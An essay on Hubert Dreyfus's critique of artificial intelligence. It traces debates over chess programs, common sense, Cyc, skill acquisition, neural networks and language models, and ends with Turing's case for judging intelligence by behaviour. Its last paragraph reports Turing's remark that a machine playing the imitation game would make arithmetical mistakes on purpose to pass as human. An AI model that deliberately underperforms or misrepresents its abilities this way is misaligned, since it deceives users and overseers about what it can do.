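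| Matches in the row | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The winning rule is to leave the opponent with an even total in every column. Here only the twos are odd, so the player takes two matches from the row of 3. This leaves rows of 1, 4 and 5, with two fours, no twos and two ones. The opponent must change exactly one row, which makes at least one column odd. Suppose the opponent takes the whole row of 5, leaving rows of 1 and 4. The player then reduces the 4 to 1. The opponent must take one of the two remaining matches, and the player takes the other and wins.

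The rule works because a player who faces an odd column can always make every column even. The player picks a row that contributes to the largest odd column, removes that contribution, and adjusts the smaller columns as needed. The row always ends up with fewer matches, so the move is legal. An empty table has even totals, so only the player who follows the rule can leave the table empty. Nimrod, a computer exhibited at the 1951 Festival of Britain, played nim this way without considering any sequences of moves.

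Nobody knows of a comparable rule for chess. Dreyfus had no general argument that one could not exist. Papert pointed out that whether one exists is a difficult mathematical question, which observations about human psychology cannot settle.

Dreyfus paid most attention to the third option, which Shannon himself had proposed. Shannon described a program that separates "forceful" lines of play from "pointless" ones and follows only the forceful ones in depth. The rules for doing this hold only "other things being equal". Giving up a queen for a pawn, for example, is usually foolish but sometimes wins the game. Dreyfus thought that part of expertise is knowing when to break such rules, and that experts could never turn this knowledge into further rules.

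The argument depends on what it means to compute chess. Dreyfus was right that rules with exceptions cannot guarantee perfect play, but people do not play perfectly either. A program can occasionally discard a good move and still win. Deep Blue, for example, won in 1997 without playing perfectly. The exceptions are therefore not a decisive objection if computing chess means playing well enough to beat people.

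Deep Blue also used a technique that does not fit any of the three options. Its memory held 700,000 grandmaster games. When it reached a position from one of those games, it looked up the grandmaster's move and the result of the game. It also considered how often players had chosen the move, how highly those players ranked and whether commentators had marked the move. A move that did well on these measures received a bonus. Sometimes Deep Blue played a move with a strong record right away and saved its computing time for later.

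To choose moves this way, the program used records of moves that grandmasters had made. Unlike Shannon's heuristics, this did not require anyone to put a grandmaster's judgement into words. It also did not involve tracing lines of play, and it was not a complete solution like the rule for nim. Martin and Williams call this a "neglected alternative" in Dreyfus's argument. The gap is important, since Dreyfus thought that know-how could not get into a computer because experts cannot state it as rules.

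The stored games probably explain less of Deep Blue's victory than Martin and Williams suggest. They help directly only in positions that earlier players had reached, and most games soon reach new ones. After that, Deep Blue relied on fast search and a formula for scoring positions, much as Shannon had proposed. Martin and Williams's comparison of the stored games to an early "large language model" also seems strained, because a language model can respond to sentences that nobody has written before. Later chess programs learned to judge new positions, some without using any human games.

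### Papert's memo

Papert wrote his reply in January 1968 as an internal MIT memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He said he did not care whether Dreyfus believed machines would play chess, and that his maiden Aunt Agatha held the same opinions for better reasons. He wanted to show that Dreyfus's arguments were bad. The memo is often unfair in tone, but several of its criticisms are right.

Papert disputed the line that Dreyfus drew between checkers and chess in his four areas of intelligent activity. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves in a checkers position at about seven, which gives 7^20, or about 80 million billion, sequences of twenty moves. A computer that examined a million of them a second would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. Arthur Samuel's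 checkers program played well without such an exhaustive search. A simple method had matched what people seem to do by intuition, and Papert saw no reason to assume that chess would be different in kind.

Papert also answered Dreyfus's charge that any good definition of "danger" in chess would be circular. He replied that programmers often define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of a number, for example, is the number multiplied by the factorial of the number below it, and the factorial of 0 is 1. This definition works because each step uses a smaller number and the steps end at 0. A chess program can define danger in a similar way if it stops looking ahead after a fixed number of moves. It will sometimes stop too soon and make a mistake, as people do.

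Some of the memo's examples show how risky it was for Dreyfus to say what programs could not do. One is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus had written that a machine scanning the lines point by point would register them as equal. Papert replied that some existing programs erred in the same direction as people. To identify a line, a program has to examine the area around it, and what it finds there can distort the result.

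Papert's best criticism, in hindsight, is that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers and drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the machines of the first decade. Even if those machines' failures showed that the tasks were too hard for them, Papert wrote, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. He joked that Dreyfus's theory had room for no number between "twenty" and "enormous". He also thought that the field's apparent stagnation was a sign of maturity. Aviation pioneers built whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on particular problems and might never build one. In the same way, an AI researcher might spend years on machine vision without producing anything that an outsider would call intelligent.

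The memo is weaker on everyday understanding. Papert cited Daniel Bobrow's program, which solved algebra problems stated in English, such as questions about how old Jane and Mary are. The program could resolve some ambiguities because it treated every story as a description of an algebraic relationship. Papert rightly took this as proof that a computer can use a rough expectation of the whole to interpret the parts. But Bobrow had decided in advance that every story would be about algebra, and Dreyfus was asking how a program could work out what a story was about without being told. Papert acknowledged that resolving ambiguity in ordinary language was a serious practical problem, but denied that Dreyfus had shed any light on it.

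### An outsider at MIT

The dispute began before the chess game. Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s. According to Brey, students told him that the computer had made his theories of knowledge and perception obsolete, and that Marvin Minsky's laboratory was on its way to building a machine that could know and perceive by itself. After spending the summer of 1964 at RAND, Dreyfus published a report whose title compared AI to alchemy.

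The response was personal. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Simon resented seeing RAND's name on the report, and Dreyfus remembered that his colleagues in AI did not dare be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but thought the others were behaving childishly. He recalled that he was the only member of the AI community seen eating with Dreyfus, and that he did it partly to make a point.

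Dreyfus had given his opponents some reason to be angry. He accused Simon of hiding the difficulties of computer chess in a 1962 article that made victory seem close. Papert reread the article and found that Simon had tested whether people, not computers, could find checkmating combinations by following a set of written rules. Four months after that article, Newell, Shaw and Simon published a paper that frankly described the poor state of chess programs. On this evidence, Dreyfus's accusation was unfounded. The historian Pamela McCorduck thought that Dreyfus's derisive manner had alienated the people he might have enlightened.

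Most AI researchers did not respond to Dreyfus's 1972 book, although Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, mention a critical review that year by the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, later judged that some of Dreyfus's comments had been perceptive, and that researchers might have acted on them sooner if he had been less aggressive. The hostility suggests that a young field that had made large public promises found it easier to answer Dreyfus's worst arguments, and to enjoy his defeat at chess, than to look for what was useful in the rest, though it does not show who was right.

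### First steps and moving goalposts

Dreyfus accused AI researchers of treating an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the goal, when there may be no such path. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from Bar-Hillel. His story of the man climbing a tree to reach the moon makes the same point.

In a letter answering Bernard Williams's review of the 1972 book in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus conceded that a list of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible. But he thought optimists had to show how a program could either represent the human context or do without it before they could dismiss his claim. This puts too much of the burden on the optimists, who would need such an explanation to promise success but not to say that the question was still open.

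The researchers in turn complained that Dreyfus and other sceptics kept changing what a machine had to do to count as intelligent. Dennett said this on television after Deep Blue's victory, and Papert had made a similar complaint in 1968. If a machine plays chess well, Papert wrote, a sceptic can object that someone programmed it and that it did not learn. If it does learn, the sceptic can object that it learned under artificial conditions. He called this "modus post ponens", a pun on the logical rule modus ponens, because the sceptic can always postpone the conclusion by asking for one more step.

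The complaint that Dreyfus changed his standard is fair about chess, but much less fair about ordinary language. In 1965 he used the poor play of chess programs as evidence of a limit, and by 1997 he was stressing that chess had always been a formal game. He also said in 1965 that computers would fail to use context as people do, and he was still saying so in the 1990s, with similarly simple examples. A program that understood children's stories would have met his standard, and for decades nobody could write one.

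### McCarthy and default reasoning

John McCarthy gave the most constructive reply from within symbolic AI. In 1958 he had proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic and deduce from them what to do. Common-sense rules have endless exceptions, which was a serious difficulty for this plan. A person can cross a river in a rowing boat, unless the boat leaks, the oars are missing, or something has happened that no programmer would think of.

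Ordinary logic handles this badly because a new premise can never cancel a conclusion. If "this is a boat" is enough to prove that someone can cross the river, the proof still holds after the person notices a leak, so the programmer would have to write every exception into the rule. McCarthy (1986), in *The rationalist approach to AI*, pointed to non-monotonic or default reasoning, which researchers had developed since the late 1970s. A program that reasons this way draws a conclusion unless it has information to the contrary, and withdraws the conclusion if such information turns up. In McCarthy's version, which he called circumscription, a rule might state that people can cross a river in a boat if nothing about the boat is abnormal. The program then assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the known facts require it to be.

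McCarthy applied this idea to Dreyfus's notion of ambiguity tolerance. In his example, a programmer enters a law against bribing public officials into a database for prosecutors. Years later, someone offers $5,000 to a man he believes to be the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles, but the governor never signed the man's commission. The law does not specify whether it is enough that the defendant believed the man was an official. The programmer did not need to foresee this case, because the program can assume the law is unambiguous in each case until someone points out an ambiguity.

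Default reasoning is a good answer to Dreyfus's point about the endless exceptions to a rule on duplicate presents, because a programmer can write the rule without first listing them all. It lets the program withdraw a conclusion when an exception arises, but the program still has to recognise the exception. In the story about Jack's kite, it needs a way to determine that a tear matters and the colour does not.

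McCarthy knew that more was necessary, and he was working on a way to represent contexts. A program could then record that a statement holds in, say, the Sherlock Holmes stories without treating it as true of the real world. He did not assume that the program would ever know everything about a context. He admitted that this work was unpublished and undeveloped, but thought he was entitled to mention it because Dreyfus's supposed proofs were "merely appeals to intuition". He suggested unkindly that the critics had ignored the new logic because it was too technical for them. He also said that Dreyfus's puzzles had helped him construct examples of the reasoning a program would need.

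In a companion piece, *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) accepted that the common-sense knowledge problem was "unsolved to this day" but denied that this showed it was unsolvable. Researchers had stated the problem in the 1950s and taken twenty years to come up with formal default reasoning. He also questioned Dreyfus's evidence from experience, because people can observe little of what their own brains do.

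Ten years later the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed five reviews of the 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book, including one by McCarthy, and a response by Dreyfus. By then some reviewers granted him a good deal. In *Embedded or embodied?*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1996) accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three basic faults in Dreyfus's book. One, he argued, was that Dreyfus paid too much attention to the physical form of computers and too little to social life.

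### Expert systems and Cyc

While McCarthy worked on the logic, other researchers tried to supply the knowledge. Papert had argued in 1968 that intelligence comes from having a great deal of knowledge and ways of using it, so a truly intelligent program would have to be large. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning what they said into rules for narrow tasks, such as diagnosing infections or choosing the parts of a computer system. Companies invested heavily in these programs, and many worked well on the tasks they were designed for. But the rules were expensive to maintain and gave poor results on unexpected cases, and the commercial boom ended in the late 1980s.

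Expert systems also did little to solve the problem of common sense. McCarthy observed that their rules were too specialised to go into a general database. Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher, agreed. He thought concepts chosen for a single task bring quick success but leave the programmer "painted into a corner" when the program has to grow.

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a ten-year project to write down the knowledge that people take for granted. According to Dreyfus, Cyc was supposed to contain such facts as that George Bush wears underwear, and that when Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Such knowledge is needed to understand a passage like "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." A reader knows that Mary wants the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it", the reader would know that she had smashed the window. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain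 enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. In a television programme of the early 1990s, he gave the project a 60 percent chance of success.

Dreyfus thought the programme would fail. He suggested that readers understand the passage about Mary by imagining how they would feel in front of the window, rather than by looking up facts about dogs. His opponents on the programme answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman blind from birth who could not use her hands to read braille but had gained common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body, feelings and long experience of dealing with people, which might have allowed her to learn from books. That is possible, but the case shows that a person can acquire common sense without much of the physical activity that usually goes with it.

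Dreyfus's other main objection was about relevance. A program tends to take longer to find the right facts as the facts multiply, whereas people usually find it easier to recall relevant facts about a subject as they learn more about it. Papert had dealt with a simpler version of this objection in 1968 by pointing out that nobody reads a whole telephone directory to find one number. But a directory is arranged for one kind of question, while Cyc had to answer questions that nobody had foreseen. Lenat planned to let the program search inefficiently at first, study what knowledge lets people search less, and then add that knowledge to the program. Dreyfus objected that this would only give the program more facts to search through.

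By the end of the ten years, Cyc still could not educate itself by reading. Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s and continued the work until his death in 2023. By then Cyc contained millions of statements, and businesses and government agencies had used it for particular tasks. It had not become the general foundation for AI that he had planned.

Cyc is better evidence for Dreyfus than the early programs were, because Lenat took the problem seriously and worked on it for almost forty years. But it does not show which of Dreyfus's explanations was right. A program might fail because common sense depends on bodily skills that nobody can write down as facts, or because it has the necessary facts but cannot find them in time.

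## Skill, the body and learned networks

Dreyfus expected Cyc to fail because he thought common sense consists mostly of skills, which nobody can turn into a list of facts. This view drew on his brother Stuart's account of how people begin learning a skill by following rules and later do without them. The brothers first published this account in 1980 in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a report for the US Air Force, and expanded it in their 1986 book *Mind Over Machine*. If they were right, a program built from an expert's stated rules should perform like a beginner or a competent learner, and a machine that learned from examples might do better.

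### From novice to expert

In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) followed a driver through the stages. A novice learns rules based on features that a non-driver can recognise. One such rule is to shift into second gear when the speedometer points to 10. The novice follows these rules much as a computer follows a program, and drives badly. The car stalls if the novice shifts too soon on a hill or with a heavy load.

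An advanced beginner has been in enough real situations to recognise things that nobody can define precisely, such as the sound of an engine racing or straining. The instructor can now offer maxims such as "shift up when the engine sounds as if it is racing", which would be no use to someone who had never heard a racing engine.

By the third stage, competence, the learner notices so many things that driving becomes exhausting. The learner copes by choosing a plan, which determines what to pay attention to and what to ignore. A competent driver leaving a motorway on a curve pays attention to speed and ignores the gears. The driver considers the road surface and the need to hurry, decides that the car is going too fast, and must then choose whether to ease off the accelerator or brake. No manual lists every situation with the plan that suits it, so the driver feels responsible for the choice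 and is shaken if the car begins to skid.

A proficient driver approaching a bend in the rain senses, without working it out, that the car is going too fast, but must still decide what to do. In Stuart Dreyfus's account, reactions take longer to learn because there are far more ways of reacting to a situation than of seeing it. An expert has learned the reactions too, and lifts off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount without comparing alternatives.

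The last two stages of the five-stage model describe how chess players learn to zero in. In 1965 Dreyfus could only report that they do it. According to the model, they learn from a great many cases to tell types of situation apart, and each type brings its own response to mind.

In this account, emotions such as relief and regret strengthen the ways of seeing a situation that worked and weaken the others. Patricia Benner found that student nurses who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules. Stuart Dreyfus contrasted people, to whom success and failure matter, with chess programs, which in the philosopher John Haugeland's words "do not give a damn" about winning. But a numerical score might also be used to strengthen what worked and weaken what failed.

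Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, thought that someone who learned a skill such as tying shoelaces by following rules must still be following them unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that by the same reasoning, anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones. He was right that the way people learned a skill does not show how they perform it now, so it leaves open whether they still follow the rules.

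### Evidence and objections

The brothers' most striking evidence is a demonstration in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He "more than held his own" over a series of games against a slightly weaker player of master strength. Stuart Dreyfus thought this less amazing than it looks, because almost anyone can add numbers while recognising familiar faces. By one estimate, an expert player can distinguish about 100,000 types of chess position.

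The demonstration shows that a strong player can manage fast chess with very little conscious calculation. It is much weaker evidence about slow games. Stuart Dreyfus also gives no results for Kaplan playing without the sums, so it is unclear how much they weakened his play. Nor do the games show whether the intuition comes from a fast unconscious search or from recognizing patterns stored in memory, which is how Simon came to explain expert intuition. A brain-imaging study that Stuart Dreyfus discusses does not settle this either. It found that activity in amateurs and grandmasters was concentrated in different regions during play, and the researchers inferred that grandmasters were retrieving stored patterns. He objected, reasonably, that the images show only that the two groups' brains work differently.

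The psychologists Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, point out that Dreyfus and Simon disagreed about almost everything but both regarded intuition as a mark of expertise. Gobet and Chassy complain that the Dreyfus brothers relied largely on anecdotes and the reader's own experience, and they see no good evidence that learners pass through separate stages. They explain intuition by templates, which are patterns in memory with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. A program could store templates, although a player acquires them through practice rather than from an expert's stated rules.

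Their most serious objection is that experts look ahead a good deal when they need to, as researchers have repeatedly found since the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied chess players thinking aloud in the 1940s. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) called this objection a caricature, because *Mind Over Machine* has a section on how experts deliberate. In *Reply to Dreyfus & Rousse*, Gobet (2018) answered that this section begins by treating look-ahead search as uncharacteristic of experts. He also quoted the Dreyfus brothers' statement that "experts act arationally", by which they meant without consciously breaking a situation into parts and recombining them.

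Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) later restated the model in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, stressing that experts act without making decisions only "when things are proceeding normally". A skilled person in an unfamiliar situation may drop back to an earlier stage, and experts have their own way of deliberating, which differs from a novice's calculations. The model now also includes a sixth stage, mastery, for highly motivated performers.

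This version is consistent with a grandmaster thinking for twenty minutes, but it predicts less, since it allows an expert both to calculate and to act on intuition. For their argument against symbolic AI, though, the brothers needed only the modest claim that much of an expert's ability lies in recognising things that the expert cannot put into rules. The evidence on search does not refute that claim.

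### Relevance, bodies and concerns

An expert driver responds to the wet road and ignores the colour of the car in front. Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain how some things come to matter and others do not. Heidegger's best-known example is a carpenter using a hammer. While the work goes well, the carpenter does not think about the hammer's properties. It is for driving in nails, and it belongs with other equipment and with the carpenter's purposes. The carpenter notices its weight only if it is too heavy for the job. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that the skill of using a hammer need not involve any mental description of it.

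Dreyfus thought that everyone is an expert in this sense at dealing with ordinary rooms. People know that rooms have floors and that walls can have windows, but do not consult these facts when they walk in. They ignore the dust unless they are janitors, and the windows unless the room is hot. In a seventeenth-century nobleman's drawing room, a visitor could know many facts about the furniture and still not know what to pay attention to.

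The body contributes to this by giving people both skills and needs. Things look near, reachable or blocked to someone who has to move around and pick them up, and a closed window matters to someone who can feel too hot. Dreyfus found unintended support in Lenat's plans for Cyc. Lenat noticed that almost every sentence in a newspaper contains metaphors, and he expected these to reduce to a set of primitive ideas, including up, down, pain, cold, tasting and exhaustion. Dreyfus remarked that Lenat did not seem bothered that these all come from having a body.

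Other concerns come from culture. Dreyfus took an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described a society in which a return gift must be different from the first and come later, because handing back an identical object at once amounts to a refusal. People who grew up there know what to give and when. They can even invent a new occasion for a gift, and others will see that it was right. A database of facts about past gifts would not obviously help a program understand the new gift.

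These examples are good evidence that people get their sense of relevance from their bodies and cultures, but weaker evidence that a machine could get it no other way. A person ignores the dust because of what they want from the room. A system might learn to ignore it too, given enough examples of what people in rooms pay attention to.

### Collins's reply

Harry Collins accepted that intelligence requires know-how of this kind, but thought that people get most of it from one another. He put the two alternatives in the title of his 1996 review of Dreyfus, *Embedded or embodied?* In *The New Orthodoxy*, Collins (2008) agreed that the typical human body shapes human language, but denied that each speaker needs a typical body to learn it. A speaker needs only enough of a body to take part in conversation, which might mean little more than a brain, ears and a larynx. He drew a comparison with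 a rabbit that has lost two legs, which will probably die soon but can father a perfectly formed baby rabbit first. In the same way, he argued, damage to a person's body need not affect the language that the person speaks.

Collins and his colleagues tested this with versions of Turing's game. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people talking about colours, and judges could not tell their answers from those of people with normal colour vision. Collins himself had studied gravitational-wave physicists for years. When others in the field questioned him and a real physicist, knowing that only one of the two was real, he passed as a physicist. He calls this interactional expertise, meaning that someone can talk fluently about a practice without being able to carry it out.

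Dreyfus objected that people do not understand surgery unless they can tell thousands of different cuts apart and judge which is appropriate. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2007) replied that a person could learn to talk fluently about the purpose of each cut without being able to recognise any of them on sight.

The experiments are good evidence that people can gain a great deal of understanding through conversation about things they haven't experienced. They are weaker evidence about machines, because the people tested may have needed other, related experience to make sense of what they heard. A colour-blind person still sees shapes, light and shade, and Collins has handled plenty of physical equipment, though he has never detected a gravitational wave.

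Collins's view did not make him optimistic about AI. He divided cycling into balancing and riding in traffic. A machine can balance a bicycle with gyroscopes, and it doesn't matter that people balance by feel. But riding in traffic requires understanding local conventions, which are very different in China and America, and he saw no foreseeable way for a machine to learn them. In 2007 he wrote that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test unless somebody found a way to embed it in social life.

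Collins and Dreyfus may have disagreed less than they thought. Selinger (2008) argued in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence* that Collins had mistaken Dreyfus's philosophy of the body for an attack on every possible form of AI. Collins answered that Dreyfus often wrote as if making a general claim about bodies and intelligence, but agreed that his and Dreyfus's positions would be closer if Selinger was right. Dreyfus's writing on neural networks helps settle this, because these networks do not depend on rules that a programmer has written.

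### What Dreyfus expected of neural networks

Critics of the five-stage model asked what could produce expert behaviour if not symbols and rules. Newell and Simon had counted the lack of a rival explanation as the main evidence for their hypothesis. In *Mind Over Machine*, the brothers suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, each paired with a successful response. Dreyfus later called this "somewhat vague and implausible". Neural networks, which were regaining popularity at the time, gave him a much better answer.

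During training, a procedure compares a network's output for each example with the correct output and slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the difference. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s, learned to read English aloud this way. It received seven characters at a time and had to produce the sound of the middle one. Its first attempts were noise, but after many hours of training, a native speaker could easily understand it.

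Researchers who trained NETtalk several times from different starting points found no consistent set of features inside it. Dreyfus took this as a sign that a system can cope with a domain without having a theory of it, as he had argued people can. The result supports his view less than it seemed to, because researchers have since found circuits in some trained networks that look like rules.

The Dreyfus brothers still doubted that networks would become intelligent, and wrote in 1988 that the approach might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They worried about generalisation. A network has to treat new cases as the same type as those it trained on, but any set of examples fits many different types.

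Dreyfus illustrated this in 1992 with a story about the army. Researchers trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks in it from photographs of the forest without them. It did well even on photographs held out of training, but failed on photographs taken later. Somebody then noticed that the original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gave no source for the story, and it may be a legend, but learned systems do make mistakes of this sort.

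A designer can prevent some of these mistakes by restricting what a network can learn. The brothers objected that the common sense would then be the designer's. They thought a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to generalise as people do. If it had to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, without a trainer to specify them, it would also need human desires and emotions and a body that could get hurt. These remarks go well beyond symbolic AI, so Collins had not simply misread Dreyfus. They also don't rule out a network that learns from what people have already said and done.

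By 1992 Dreyfus was interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is told only how good or bad the results were. A backgammon program had reached the level of a good human tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. He thought reinforcement learning fitted human skill well, since people also learn mainly by trial and error. But a real environment contains many more situations than a system can meet in training, and he wrote that "no one has any idea" how to make a machine generalise to the rest as people do.

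He also doubted that such a system could learn what is relevant. Suppose a baseball manager has to choose between two batters. The second has a lower average overall but a higher one in day games, and this is a day game. He also does worse against left-handed pitchers, and today's pitcher is left-handed. More statistics will not settle which of these facts should decide the choice, and Dreyfus thought only experience could.

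Some AI researchers had also taken up Heidegger's ideas. Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT wrote programs that played computer games without building an internal model of the world. The programs represented things by their relation to the program's own activity, as in "the cup I am drinking from", and responded directly to what was in front of them. Dreyfus admired the work but noted that the programmers had still decided in advance what could be relevant.

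In a 2007 paper on why "Heideggerian AI" had failed, Dreyfus turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain learns which smells matter to it. He thought that even a machine built on that model would have to respond to significance "as it shows up specifically for human beings", which would require something very like a human body with human needs and a cultural background. Collins complained that the paper mentioned culture only in passing, and that Dreyfus treated people as just another species of animal. He wrote that imagining an artificial rabbit is very different from imagining an artificial member of a community that speaks a language.

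### What learned systems can do

Chess is a clean test of the idea that an expert can see the right move, because a programmer can remove search from a program and see how well it plays. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on positions from ten million chess games. It learned to predict the scores that Stockfish, a powerful conventional chess program, had given to the legal moves in those positions, about 15 billion scores in all. During play, the network scored each legal move and chose the best, without working through any replies. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength, in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

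That is about as close as a machine could come to Stuart Dreyfus's description of a grandmaster. Unlike Deep Blue with its records of old games, the network could also judge positions nobody had reached before. Search was still involved, because Stockfish used it to produce the scores. A human grandmaster's intuition may also come partly from years of slow analysis. But the network became an expert without feeling relief or regret, so at least in chess those emotions are not needed to get past competence.

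Everyday language is a harder test than a game, because no fixed rules determine what is relevant. Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, discussed the sentence "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small". To translate the sentence into French, a program has to link "it" to the suitcase, since the French words for trophy and suitcase differ in gender. If the last word were "big", "it" would refer to the trophy.

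Collins was impressed by what networks had learned from the language of the internet. He even called their racism and sexism a triumph of a kind, since it showed that they could absorb the culture around them. But he thought they could not reliably handle problems like the trophy and suitcase sentence, because they did not know the social world those objects belong to. While he was finishing the paper, the computer scientist Ernest Davis told him that machines now got about 90 per cent of these problems right, against nearly 100 per cent for people. Collins replied that there were many other simple problems they could not solve.

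Language models have since become good at most of those as well. They can easily answer Charniak's question about which kite Janet would have to take back. In 2008 Collins proposed testing machines by having them edit short passages. One passage had a sentence about what his spell-checker would miss, containing the phrases "weerd processor" and "world processor". A good editor would see that both mistakes were deliberate, and a current language model can explain why an editor should leave them alone.

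Dreyfus and Collins would both have been surprised that language models, which have no human bodies and no ordinary place in society, use context well enough to answer questions the two men chose because they seemed to require a human background. Collins's theory comes closer to explaining the success, because training on a vast amount of human writing is something like immersion in a language community, although an odd kind that consists mostly of what people wrote to one another. Collins also wanted machines to keep up as society changed. He wrote that a chess program with humanlike understanding, playing in April 2020, would have made small talk about the pandemic before its first move. A language model can do this only if its training is recent or it can look up the news, as many now can.

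Using a hammer or working in a kitchen is closer to the skills Dreyfus described than producing sentences is. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot with two arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Its network had learned from recordings of people operating robots and from pictures and text on the web. The robot still made mistakes, but nobody had written rules for where dishes go. Its training also drew on other people's kitchens and other robots' movements, and it had no needs of its own that would make anything matter to it.

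Fluent language models arrived before robots that could reliably tidy a room. This order fits Dreyfus's argument if bodily skills are hard to learn from words. A simpler explanation is that the web holds far more text than recordings of robot movements.

### Was Dreyfus right?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes an argument by contradiction that favours Dreyfus on rules. If human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such rules can exist, and the most valuable abilities of language models must be the ones that rules cannot capture.

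The proof does not work as it stands. The expert systems people wrote were weaker than language models, but this does not show that every possible one would be. Cheng's second argument uses an ancient Chinese story about a butcher called Cook Ding. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the force he applies, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng thinks that no number of separate if-then rules could capture such a continuous web of relations. Yet a language model runs on a digital computer, which stores each connection strength as a finite string of digits and follows explicit instructions for arithmetic on these numbers. A discrete machine can therefore have at least some skills of this kind.

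Decades of interviewing experts and writing down common sense produced much less than training networks on examples did. Dreyfus was right that people could not get this know-how into a machine by stating it as rules, but wrong to conclude in 1965 that digital computers could not have it.

His claims about the body have held up less well. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that language models already have human-level intelligence, replied that people would still call someone intelligent who could answer any question but never moved or acted physically. This is a good answer to anyone who makes physical action part of the definition of intelligence, but Dreyfus's main claim was that a system without a human body would not be able to give the answers. Language models are better evidence against this claim. They translate, write software and discuss surgery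 without ever having had a body, so a system evidently does not need one of its own for a large part of intellectual work.

Defenders of Dreyfus can say that language models depend on human bodies, because people with bodies wrote nearly all the text that the models first learned from. Martin and Williams prefer to think of ChatGPT as one component of a larger system, in which human partners produce and select the text and write the prompts. Similarly, Collins thought in 2021 that a single machine might acquire a human culture through language alone, but that a society of machines would need humanlike bodies to create such a culture and keep it going. He suggested that talking dogs would not keep a word for "tennis racket" unless they stayed in touch with people. Language models cannot show whether he is right about a society of machines, because they started from human text.

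Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, grants that the engineering has succeeded but objects that networks capture relevance without caring about anything. Most language models use a mechanism called attention to handle context. When the network processes the word "it" in the story about Jack, it scores each earlier word by multiplying two lists of numbers together, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If there were only two candidates, the new kite with a score of 2 and the old kite with a score of 0, their weights would be e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88, and e⁰/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.12. The network would therefore draw mainly on what it has stored about the new kite. Training sets the numbers behind the scores, so the network avoids the regress because it needs no further rule to determine which rule applies.

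Shakeri objects that the network calculates how relevant one word is to another, but nothing matters to the network itself. A person who misreads a situation, by contrast, may have something to lose. Shakeri infers that a model can assign 60 per cent confidence to one interpretation, but cannot recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of probabilities, or question whether it should be optimising at all.

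Part of this claim is about behaviour, and that part looks too strong. Language models quite often tell users that a question rests on a mistake, or that more calculation will not make a personal decision for them. A lack of concern might still cause other failures, such as continuing a task long after a sensible person would have stopped. Such failures would be a good reason to look for a lack of concern. But if a machine without concerns always behaved like a person with them, Dreyfus's predictions about what machines cannot do would no longer support Shakeri's case.

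## The case for judging intelligence by behaviour

On the behavioural view, the capacity to behave intelligently is enough for intelligence. Anyone who says that a machine without concerns would not be intelligent, however well it behaved, rejects this view. Its defenders have reasons that do not depend on confusing having a mind with showing signs of one, although the view can look like that confusion. The best-known reasons come from Turing's 1950 paper.

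### Turing's reasons

Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" because its meaning seemed to depend on how people ordinarily use the words. Answering it would then mean taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd.

Turing favoured typed conversation partly because it separates intellectual capacities from physical ones. He saw little point in covering a thinking machine in artificial skin to make it more human. He also did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. An interrogator could still identify a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds receives the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine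 programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose.

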